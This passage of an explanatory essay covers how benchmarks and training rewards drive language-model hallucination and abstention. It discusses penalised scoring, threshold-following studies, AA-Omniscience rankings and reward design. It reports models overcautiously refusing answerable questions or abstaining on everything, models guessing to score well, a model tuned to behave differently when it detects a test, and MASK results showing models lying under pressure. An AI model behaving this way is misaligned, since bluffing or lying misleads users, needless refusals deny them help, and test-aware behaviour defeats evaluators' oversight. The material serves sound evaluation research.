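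Others expect the problem to disappear as models get better or search the web. Some systems already answer nearly all of SimpleQA correctly. But Kalai and colleagues point out that some real questions have no findable answer, and when a search fails, scoring by accuracy still rewards a guess.

It is harder to show that leaderboards are a main cause. Laboratories train their models on rewards they choose and mostly keep private, and the product developers whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed often trusted internal tests over public ones. Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", but argue that developers choose training methods and finished models partly by their scores, which favours the ones that guess. This is plausible, and the interviews about falling scores support it, but no laboratory has published a record of such decisions.

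Models also differ widely in how often they abstain, although their developers compete on the same leaderboards. Before Epoch AI added its instruction to guess, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of Epoch's questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. OpenAI's abstention rate rose from 1% to 52% between two of its small models without any change to the main leaderboards. Companies evidently have considerable freedom to train models that abstain.

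Kalai and colleagues accept that hallucination rates have fallen substantially, but argue that reducing hallucinations also lowers a model's accuracy. In their 2026 experiments, a simple check that withheld inconsistent answers reduced the errors of four leading models but lowered the accuracy of each. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. A company may accept that loss for the sake of its users, so hallucination rates can fall even if leaderboards reward guessing.

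Ravikumar takes up the same objection and conjectures that training for honesty helps mainly where a model detects its own uncertainty, so it would do little about confident errors. But a penalty has the same limit in the short run, since a model that is wrongly sure of an answer will give it at any threshold. Changing the score would help with those errors only if it led developers to improve the model's estimates of its own reliability.

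The Tülu results suggest that the reward used in training causes guessing more directly than leaderboards do. Ravikumar argues that changing a leaderboard would affect which finished models look best, but would change the training reward only where developers train on the benchmark itself. Leaderboards and training rewards are related, because marking answers right or wrong is as convenient for training as for testing. Still, a laboratory could compete on a leaderboard that penalised errors while training its models with a reward that never favours "I don't know".

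## Stating the penalty in the question: the 2026 proposal and its tests

In ATIS, TREC filtering and speaker recognition, developers read the scoring rule and set their system's threshold to suit it. A language model can receive the rule as part of its input, so Kalai and colleagues propose including it in the test question. They call a question an *open rubric* if it includes the scores for errors and abstentions, and a *closed rubric* if it doesn't. Nearly all the tests on the main AI leaderboards use closed rubrics.

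### The instruction and the reasons for it

One of the proposal's sample instructions tells the model that "correct answers receive 1 and incorrect answers receive −1", and that it should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. When the test is scored on plain accuracy, the instruction is to make a best guess, because only correct answers earn credit. The questions stay the same, so organisers could convert existing tests.

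The main reason to state the penalty is that the right one depends on the situation. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does little harm, but inventing the weight limit of a lift could do a lot. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify by how much.

With a closed rubric, the organiser sets a penalty for wrong answers without disclosing it to the model, so a sensible model can lose points by assuming a different one. Suppose a model answers only when it is at least 75% sure, which would suit a penalty of 3, but the hidden penalty is 1. Each time it withholds an answer with a 60% chance of being right, it scores an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points less than a rival that answers.

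If the question states the penalty for a wrong answer, the same model can guess when there is none and abstain when it is high, as students do. A cautious model then no longer loses plain accuracy by abstaining, which is why GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini once the instructions told both to guess. Organisers can also ask the same questions at several penalties to see whether a model adjusts, much as NIST came to score speaker recognisers under two weightings of errors.

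### Four frontier models and a consistency check

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They used penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, which correspond to thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. They described the penalties to the models as partial credit for abstaining.

They wanted to know which kind of test would reward a developer for adding a simple safeguard, a consistency check. The model answers the question twice and judges whether its two answers agree. If the answers agree, the system returns the first one, and otherwise it abstains. The table gives the scores at the two lower penalties, on the scale where a system that never answers scores 0 at L = 1.

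| Model | Check | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | no | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | no | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | no | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | no | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
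| Claude Opus 4.5 | yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The check lowers each model's plain accuracy, shown in the first column, by 3 to 13 points, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. The check improves every model's score in the other columns, and with an open rubric it also helped at penalties of 3 and 9.

Much of this benefit comes from the penalty rather than from stating it. At L = 1, the check raises all four scores even with a closed rubric. Stating the rule has a separate effect, which is clearest without the check. There, GPT-5's score at L = 1 rises from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, presumably because they withheld more doubtful answers. Claude Opus 4.5 withheld fewer answers when instructed to guess, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. Its closed-rubric scores imply that it had been leaving about a third of the questions unanswered.

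Abstaining is pointless at zero penalty, so the researchers replaced the check there with one that picks the better of the two answers. The gains reported under every open rubric therefore come from two different checks. Both use three requests to the model instead of one, and the study did not control for this difference.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below 0 without the check, so a system that never answered would have beaten them. Of the answers they gave, fewer than 75% were right at a penalty of 3 and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still answered too often. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence. It is unclear from the scores alone whether a model overestimates its chances or estimates them well and disregards the rule. Poor utility scores at TREC were ambiguous in the same way.

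### Abstaining without following the threshold

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried to separate these possibilities. To follow a stated threshold, a model must be able to abstain, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. Moon tested 12 checkpoints (saved versions) from three stages of training of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, which are small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon used short factual questions and worded the rule as in the study by Kalai and colleagues.

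In some tests Moon added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the percentage of 500 questions on which each model abstained. The last three rows show larger models that Moon tested for comparison. A model that follows the rule should abstain more often as the threshold rises.

| Model | Rule only, 50% | 75% | 90% | Rule and line, 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
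| OLMo 3 7B, final | 80 | 70 | 68 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 8 | 4 | 3 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 24 | 20 | 19 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40 | 36 | 37 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 17 | 19 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17 | 16 | 14 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

At a threshold of 75%, the line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. A higher threshold should also raise abstention, but moving it from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Because models given the line abstained about as often under a lenient threshold as under a strict one, an organiser who saw only the 91% might wrongly conclude that they were obeying a strict rule.

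Abstention was already at 93%, which left little room for it to rise, but this can't be the whole explanation because it also hardly rose in Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, which abstained much less. The models may have been less than 50% confident in nearly all their answers, in which case a constant abstention rate would be consistent with the rule. If so, they were underconfident. Using a different method, described below, Moon could pick out a subset containing 46% of the questions, on which the models' answers were right 71% of the time.

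Decisions on individual questions give stronger evidence that models don't follow the rule. A model whose confidence in an answer stays the same breaks the rule if it abstains at a 75% threshold but answers at 90%. Without the added line, the 12 checkpoints made at least one such reversal on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one checkpoint did so on 40%. The stated threshold might itself change a model's confidence, so not every reversal proves that the model ignored the rule.

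### Supplying the probability

Moon also ran a probe that gave the model its chance of being right, so it only had to compare two numbers. The model received a question, its own earlier answer, the chance that this answer was correct (80%, for example), and the scoring rule. It then chose whether to give the answer or abstain. At 80%, it should answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when the threshold is 90%. At 40% or 95%, it should make the same choice under both thresholds.

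Moon measured how much the model's probability of answering fell when the threshold changed, in cases where the rule switched from answering to abstaining. Moon then subtracted the fall in cases where the rule prescribed the same action at both thresholds. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. A model that responded gradually to the threshold would also score below 1, but one with a typical smooth response curve would still score 0.22.

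The probe is imperfect, because the responses of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 depended about as much on the models' own assessment of the answer as on the supplied figure. When Moon removed the question and answer, leaving only the numbers, the average rose to 0.18.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, found a larger contrast of the same kind in six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one setting, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6% to 42% of the time on the science questions of GPQA. When they were offered a gamble with the same payoffs but no question to answer, they refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could evidently weigh payoffs, but mostly failed to when they also had to answer a question.

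Wu and colleagues split the task into three separate requests, in which each model first answered the question, then estimated its confidence, and then decided whether to submit the answer. With 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, this raised the average GPQA score from −3.47 to −1.31. Listing the same steps in a single request brought almost no improvement. With separate requests, however, models refused some questions even when random guessing would have earned points on average. With 8 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the average fell from 40% of the maximum to 36%.

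### A threshold outside the model

If a model does not apply the threshold, a separate program can. Moon told the models never to abstain, asked them in a new conversation whether each answer was true, and used questions with known answers to convert the replies into probabilities that the answers were correct. A program then released an answer only if its probability exceeded the stated threshold, so raising the threshold can never increase the number of answers released.

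The table compares this method with the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. The gain is how far a score exceeds that of a system that never answers, on the scale where an abstention earns partial credit. The last column shows results for a program that released exactly the right answers.

| Threshold | Answered with the line | Answered with the program | Gain with the line | Gain with the program | Best possible gain |
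|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

The program has a clear advantage only at 50%. At 75% the difference between the two methods is within the margin of error, and at 90% neither is much better than not answering.

The program also needs known answers to similar questions. These figures come from a conversion that Moon worked out on the same kinds of questions as those in the test. When Moon worked it out on one dataset, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA, the program's score at the 75% threshold was lower than that of a system that never answers. Kamath and colleagues had the same problem with unfamiliar questions in 2020.

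Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, applied a threshold directly to models' stated confidence. In their test, RiskEval, they told ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, the penalty for wrong answers, which went up to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models answered almost every question however high the penalty, and an extra instruction to base the decision on their confidence made hardly any difference.

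Applying the threshold afterwards improved all ten scores at penalties of 10 and above. GPT-5-mini's average score, divided by 1 + L to make scores comparable across penalties, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But every model still scored below zero, because the models' stated confidence was much too high. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, with a calibration error of 84%.

The instructions may partly explain why the models did not abstain more. They allowed models to abstain but also told them to "Provide your best answer". GPT-5-mini left 63% of SimpleQA unanswered when Kalai and colleagues stated no rule, but the questions were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

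### Where larger models did better

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports more encouraging results for large models. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA questions and told them to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose. The threshold and GPT-4o's own confidence influenced its decision to answer or abstain about equally.

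GPT-4o was nevertheless far too cautious. At a stated threshold of 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer even when its confidence was 80%. The wording that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. The Gemma results are therefore evidence of what the model can do with a favourable instruction, not of how it usually responds.

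Some of the disagreement may arise because only some of the studies stated the threshold. This study and the one by Kalai and colleagues gave the models a threshold to use, while RiskEval and Wu and colleagues gave only the payoffs, so a model had to work out the threshold itself. But Moon's small models were also given the threshold, and it mostly didn't change their behavior. On a corrected set of SimpleQA questions, none of the four final versions abstained detectably more at 90% than at 75%, unlike the frontier models. I think large models respond to a threshold if the instruction states it outright, although too weakly or too cautiously. No study has varied both model size and the form of the instruction, and all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

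Other kinds of instruction also have an effect. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models for their confidence, announced the payoffs, and added guidance that stressed truthfulness and humility. A smaller share of the models' answers were then false. The researchers also made each model give a best guess on the questions it had declined, which shows whether it declined the right ones. According to Moon, the researchers found that models reacted far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. Moon's models hardly reacted to the size of that reward, and Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns anything may matter more than how much it earns.

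### Ordinary questions and hedged answers

Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics are closer to everyday use, because people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. An open rubric also makes it clear that the question is a test. A developer could train a model to be cautious only when it receives such an instruction and to guess the rest of the time, and good scores at every penalty would not reveal this. Organisers would therefore still need some closed-rubric questions, with penalties that suit the subject.

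Results also depend on the wording. At a threshold of 75%, two paraphrases of the rule produced average abstention rates of 10% and 35% in Moon's 12 checkpoints, and a version expressed in points produced 24%. A line that allowed "I don't know" and mentioned no threshold produced 55%. These differences are much larger than any that the threshold caused. A leaderboard would need fixed wording to make scores comparable, and probably several versions to avoid rewarding models that happen to react well to one.

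The grader matters for a similar reason. Under the rule alone, Moon's main grader, a language model, counted 20% of replies as abstentions, but more than a third of these contained no abstention in their first sentence. A simpler program that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" found almost no abstentions by OLMo 2, Tulu 3 or SmolLM3. On a random sample, the language model matched Moon's final labels 97% of the time and the program 84%. At a penalty of 9, a vague wrong reply scores nine points lower if the grader counts it as an error rather than an abstention.

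Many useful replies are neither plain answers nor abstentions. "Probably 1874, but I'm not certain" gives a user more information than "I don't know", and is more honest than "1874" when the model is uncertain. If the grader counts it as an answer, it gets the same score as "1874". Kalai and colleagues describe their three categories as deliberately simple, and would like later tests to handle phrases such as "I would guess". Weather forecasters have had a score for uncertain forecasts since 1950, but it requires a numerical probability, and people seldom ask chatbots for one.

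## Rankings and training that penalise wrong answers, 2024 to 2026

A test's organiser can subtract wrong answers from the published score without stating the penalty in the question, and leave developers to respond. SimpleQA made this possible in 2024 by counting abstentions separately from wrong answers, but people mostly quoted its accuracy. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes rankings, released a test whose headline metric includes a penalty for wrong answers.

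### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 factual questions across 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and an abstention earns 0. The total is scaled to run from −100 to 100. The error penalty L is therefore 1, so a model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

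The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives much the same reason for penalising wrong answers as Kalai and colleagues gave two months earlier, which is that scoring without a penalty rewards guessing. At launch, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones, so a system that never answered would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a score only slightly above zero.

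The company also publishes a *hallucination rate*, which is the share of a model's failures that were wrong answers:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines the other 20. Its score is 50 − 30 = 20, and its hallucination rate is 30/50, or 60%. The name is easy to misread because the rate is a share of the questions the model didn't get right, not of all questions. A model that got 90 questions right and 10 wrong would have a rate of 100%, and one that declined nearly everything would have a rate near zero.

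In October 2026 the company replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It dropped questions that most models could answer, along with 600 it had published, and corrected ambiguous ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54 before the November model releases, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%.

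The published figures are enough to work out roughly what the first and third models did.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly and would have ranked first on accuracy alone, but it made almost five times as many errors. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it did not reach the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

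Developers do not seem to have tuned their models to the new test's public questions. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public and private parts of the test, and the average difference was only 0.2 points.

### The weight of errors in the overall index

Many people see only the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests. Version 4.0 added AA-Omniscience in January 2026. The index uses accuracy and the "non-hallucination rate" (100% minus the hallucination rate) as separate components, rather than the penalised score. The table gives their weights, from VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* for version 4.0 and from Artificial Analysis's methodology page for the rest.

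| Index version | In use from | Accuracy | Non-hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January 2026 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | 8% | 4% |
| 4.2 to 5.0.1 | September 2026 | 10% | 5% |

Weighting accuracy twice as heavily as hallucination rate, instead of equally, made guessing more attractive. A model that gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 25 has a hallucination rate of 25/50, because 25 of its 50 failures are wrong answers. If it answers one of the declined questions correctly, its accuracy rises by one point, but its hallucination rate also rises by about one point, to 25/49. If it answers incorrectly, its hallucination rate rises by two points. With equal weights, this model gained nothing from answering even when it was right. With accuracy weighted double, answering raises its expected score when it is at least about 67% sure.

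That is still a stricter threshold than the 50% in AA-Omniscience's own score. But the non-hallucination rate makes up only 5% of the index, so a developer can offset points lost there with slightly better results on programming or office work.

GPT-5.5, for example, led the index by three points in April 2026 despite a hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). It also had the highest accuracy on that test, 57%. So out of every 100 questions, it answered about 57 correctly and 37 incorrectly, and did not commit to an answer on only six. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%. If GPT-5.5 had matched that rate without losing any right answers, it would have gained about three more index points and doubled its lead.

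Claude Opus 5 narrowly took first place in July with 61 points. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reports that its accuracy was 7 points higher than its predecessor's and its hallucination rate 14 points higher, at 50%, because it answered more often when uncertain. Under the index's weights at the time, the higher accuracy added 0.56 index points and the higher hallucination rate subtracted 0.56, so the two changes cancelled out.

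A developer can also gain noticeably from the non-hallucination component. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in the summer, had a hallucination rate of 92%. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 51%, and its accuracy was 4 points higher (*GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, Artificial Analysis, 2026). The lower hallucination rate accounted for about two of the six index points that Astra gained, and without them it would not have tied for first place. OpenAI has not said whether the index influenced the change. Astra's results show that a laboratory can cut errors sharply without lowering accuracy, at least from one generation of models to the next.

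### What laboratories and other benchmarks report

OpenAI's published guidelines, the Model Spec, rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one. A written ranking does not guarantee the behaviour, however: GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong answer in 92% of the cases where it did not give a right one. OpenAI has published abstention rates for some models, but it also promotes its models with scores that do not show how often they abstain. For example, *Introducing GPT-5.5* cites the Intelligence Index as a weighted average of ten outside evaluations, including AA-Omniscience.

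Anthropic reports penalised scores more directly. Its system cards, the technical documents it publishes with new models, include results on factual questions scored as the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. When AA-Omniscience launched, Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates. The rate later rose with Opus 5, although Anthropic was already tracking such errors, so publishing the figure evidently does not stop a company from accepting more of them.

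As of December 2026, no major AI benchmark appears to have replaced accuracy or pass rate with a headline metric that penalises wrong answers. The October release of HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, was an obvious opportunity to do so. Models must still state their confidence in each answer, but Artificial Analysis ranks them by the share of questions they answer correctly. The programming and science tests in its index also give no credit for admitting failure. In AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, an agent has the option to abandon an impossible task, but the instructions include the warning "Do not use it to escape difficulty."

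Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test outside the index, has made a narrower change. Agents prepare legal documents, and three judges check each one against a list of criteria. Since version 1.1, a document that contains a material hallucination scores zero, even if it meets every criterion. This gives an agent a good reason to leave out a doubtful claim it does not need. But when a criterion requires the claim, leaving it out also scores zero, so the agent may as well guess.

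### Training with a reward for "I don't know"

Rankings can only encourage laboratories to train models differently. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) changed the training reward directly in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They trained two small open models, Granite (2 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 billion), with reinforcement learning. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −1, and "I don't know" earned a reward r that the researchers varied.

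An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining, which earns r, is better whenever p is below (1 + r)/2. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of medical entrance exam questions answered right, answered wrong and declined. Each question had four options plus "I don't know".

| Reward r | Threshold | Granite | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no "I don't know" option | – | 47 / 53 / – | 68 / 33 / – |
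| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

At r = −0.5 the threshold is 25%, which a random guess among four options meets, and neither model abstained. Both abstained more as the reward rose.

Qwen3's result at r = 0.3 is the most encouraging. Compared with the untrained model, its share of right answers fell by about 20 percentage points and its share of wrong answers fell by 22. Of the answers it gave, 82% were right, up from 68%. Withholding answers at random would not have changed that percentage, so the model had learned something about which answers to withhold.

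Granite stopped answering altogether, which was a sensible response to the reward. Always abstaining earned it 0.3 per question, whereas the untrained model, which answered everything, would have earned about −0.06. The best policy was to answer only the easiest questions, but it was barely better than abstaining. The version of Granite trained with r = 0 answered a fifth of the questions and got 71% of those right, and the same replies would have earned 0.32 with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining. Training a weak model therefore has to find a very small improvement over always abstaining. Here it settled on that policy, which had outscored filtering systems as a baseline at TREC.

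Jha and colleagues tested each model on only about 100 questions, so a result near 50% could be off by about 10 points by chance. The collapse is far too large to be due to chance, but the differences in results between neighbouring rewards may not be real.

### Teaching the phrase first

On mathematics problems without answer options, Granite almost never answered "I don't know" before training, even when the instructions allowed it, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to strengthen. After training with r = −0.25, Granite never abstained, although its accuracy rose from about 50% to 66%.

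The researchers therefore added a stage in which the model learned from example answers. In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the right answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, Granite got 35% of the mathematics problems right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 39%.

Jha and colleagues compare this with the untrained model and conclude that it halved the errors while losing only about 10 points of accuracy. The extra stage looks much worse when compared with the model that skipped it, which got 66% right and 34% wrong. By that comparison, the stage lost 31 points of right answers to avoid 8 points of wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if each error does at least about four times as much harm as a right answer does good. The two runs used different rewards for abstaining, which may explain part of the gap.

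Random examples teach a model to produce the phrase without teaching it when the phrase is true. On the medical questions, Granite with the extra stage declined to answer 21% and was right on 49% of the rest. The untrained model was right on 47%, so the extra stage had barely improved Granite's ability to recognise its errors.

A more careful method did no better. The researchers taught Granite to say "I don't know" to the questions it had got wrong, and about 60% of its replies were then abstentions. After subsequent reinforcement learning on mathematics with r = 0, the model declined 96% of the problems and got only about half of the rest right.

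Moon also tried to train a model, OLMo 3, to decide whether to answer based on a threshold stated in the prompt. After training on examples with two thresholds, the model did not follow unfamiliar ones consistently, and it stopped abstaining when Moon added one line to the prompt. Training on four thresholds made it answer less often as the threshold rose, but its decisions still disagreed with the rule too often to pass a test Moon had specified in advance. Moon cites a 2025 study by Mohamadi and colleagues in which a single model that had to adapt to the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better at high penalties than a threshold applied outside the model, but training several models would be expensive for a company whose users all share one chatbot.

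### Rewards for accurate confidence

A developer can avoid choosing a threshold by rewarding the confidence a model states. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models give both an answer and a probability q that it was right. The reward was

y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards being right, and the second is the Brier score used for weather forecasts.

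Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 60%, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. If it claims 90%, the expected reward falls to 0.27. In general, honestly reporting a probability p of being right gives an expected reward of p², so the model does best to give its most probable answer and state its real confidence. Under the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence, but when the reward for correctness is included, such an answer earns nothing.

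In the paper's experiments, this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, even on kinds of questions the models had not trained on. Ordinary training, which rewarded only right answers, made calibration worse. The method avoids a collapse like Granite's because the model always gives an answer and someone else decides whether to use it. A hospital could discard every answer with a stated confidence below 95%, while a quiz player could keep them all. Users benefit only if the product shows them the confidence figure or acts on it, and most chatbots do neither.

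### Needless refusals

Any method that makes models abstain more will withhold some correct answers. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) measured this in older OpenAI models using 50 questions, only ten of which could be answered from the supplied text. Instructing GPT-4o to abstain when the evidence was insufficient reduced its false answers from 30% of the questions to none, but also made it decline one of the ten answerable questions. One case is far too few to estimate a rate, but neither accuracy on unanswerable questions nor a hallucination rate would detect this kind of error.

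Hintsanen also tried a check outside the model. A program asked the model each question three times, then rephrased it, and measured how far the replies agreed with one another and with the supplied text. It blocked replies with too little support. The check caused no needless refusals, but it failed when two sources contradicted each other. GPT-4o would pick one source and keep repeating its answer, and the program let 70% of these replies through. Consistency checks, including the one that Kalai and colleagues tested, can miss errors that a model repeats every time.

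On a fixed set of questions, a model can rise in a ranking that penalises wrong answers by declining more often, without knowing anything new, so needless refusals matter more than they might seem to. Publishing right, wrong and declined answers separately guards against this. Artificial Analysis comes close by giving accuracy beside its score and hallucination rate, and most laboratories could do the same at no expense.

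### The grader and the size of the penalty

The grader affects penalised scores more than it affects accuracy. On AA-Omniscience, a vague reply scores a point lower if the grader counts it as wrong instead of as an abstention. The grader is a language model that sorts replies into four categories, and Artificial Analysis has used three since the launch: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and, since August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna.

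In Moon's data, the same replies from one version of OLMo 3, at a 75% threshold, received average scores that differed by 0.27 points per question depending on how abstentions were identified. One method counted a reply as an abstention only if its first sentence said so, while the other accepted a language model's judgment.

Benchmark designers must also choose the size of the penalty. Artificial Analysis said in its launch announcement that models should never make up facts, but that in other work, such as programming, it is useful for them to make attempts that might fail. Kalai and colleagues point out that even for factual questions, the right penalty depends on what the model is used for, but AA-Omniscience applies the same penalty to everything from Python libraries to health. The table shows how the two models whose results can be reconstructed score under other penalties.

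| Error penalty L | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 0.25 | 57 | 63 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 17 | −130 |

The models' order changes when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.54. Fable 5.1 is the better model at a penalty of 0.25, the value that follows from Hirschman and Pao's study of air travel users who usually noticed mistakes. At a penalty of 3, it is hardly better than a model that never answers. A buyer with a particular use in mind would do better to repeat this calculation for that use than to rely on the published order.

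### Penalties and honesty

A penalty for wrong answers is the same for a sincere mistake and a bluff, so a good score is weak evidence of honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed *The MASK Benchmark* to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They ask a model neutrally, in several ways, whether something is true. If its answers are consistent, they treat them as its belief. They then give the model a reason to state something else, for example by casting it as a company's press officer, and ask again.

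Suppose a model says, when asked neutrally, that a firm recalled its heaters last year, but when playing the firm's press officer, it tells a customer there was no recall. That reply counts as a lie, even though the model's belief was accurate. If the model had wrongly believed there was no recall, the same reply would be inaccurate but honest.

Larger models had more accurate beliefs on this test, but they were not more honest. Many leading models that did well on tests of truthfulness often lied when they had a reason to. Greater knowledge therefore did not make models reliably say what they believed, at least for models of early 2025.

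MASK also has the always-abstain problem. Its main score is the share of cases without a lie, and evading the question does not count as a lie, so a press officer who replied "I can't comment on that" to everything would get a perfect score. A model can score well on both honesty and hallucination rate by saying little, so neither result means much without a measure of how often the model gives a useful answer.

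The two tests also differ in whether the model has the answer. On AA-Omniscience, a model that states a guess as fact lacks the answer, and the penalty for wrong answers gives its developer a reason to discourage such guessing. In MASK, the model has the answer but is under pressure to hide it. Penalising wrong answers in training might still reduce such lying if the model learned a general reluctance to assert what it does not believe. It might equally learn only to say "I don't know" to obscure factual questions, as Granite did. Nobody appears to have trained a model with an error penalty and then tested whether it lies less under pressure.
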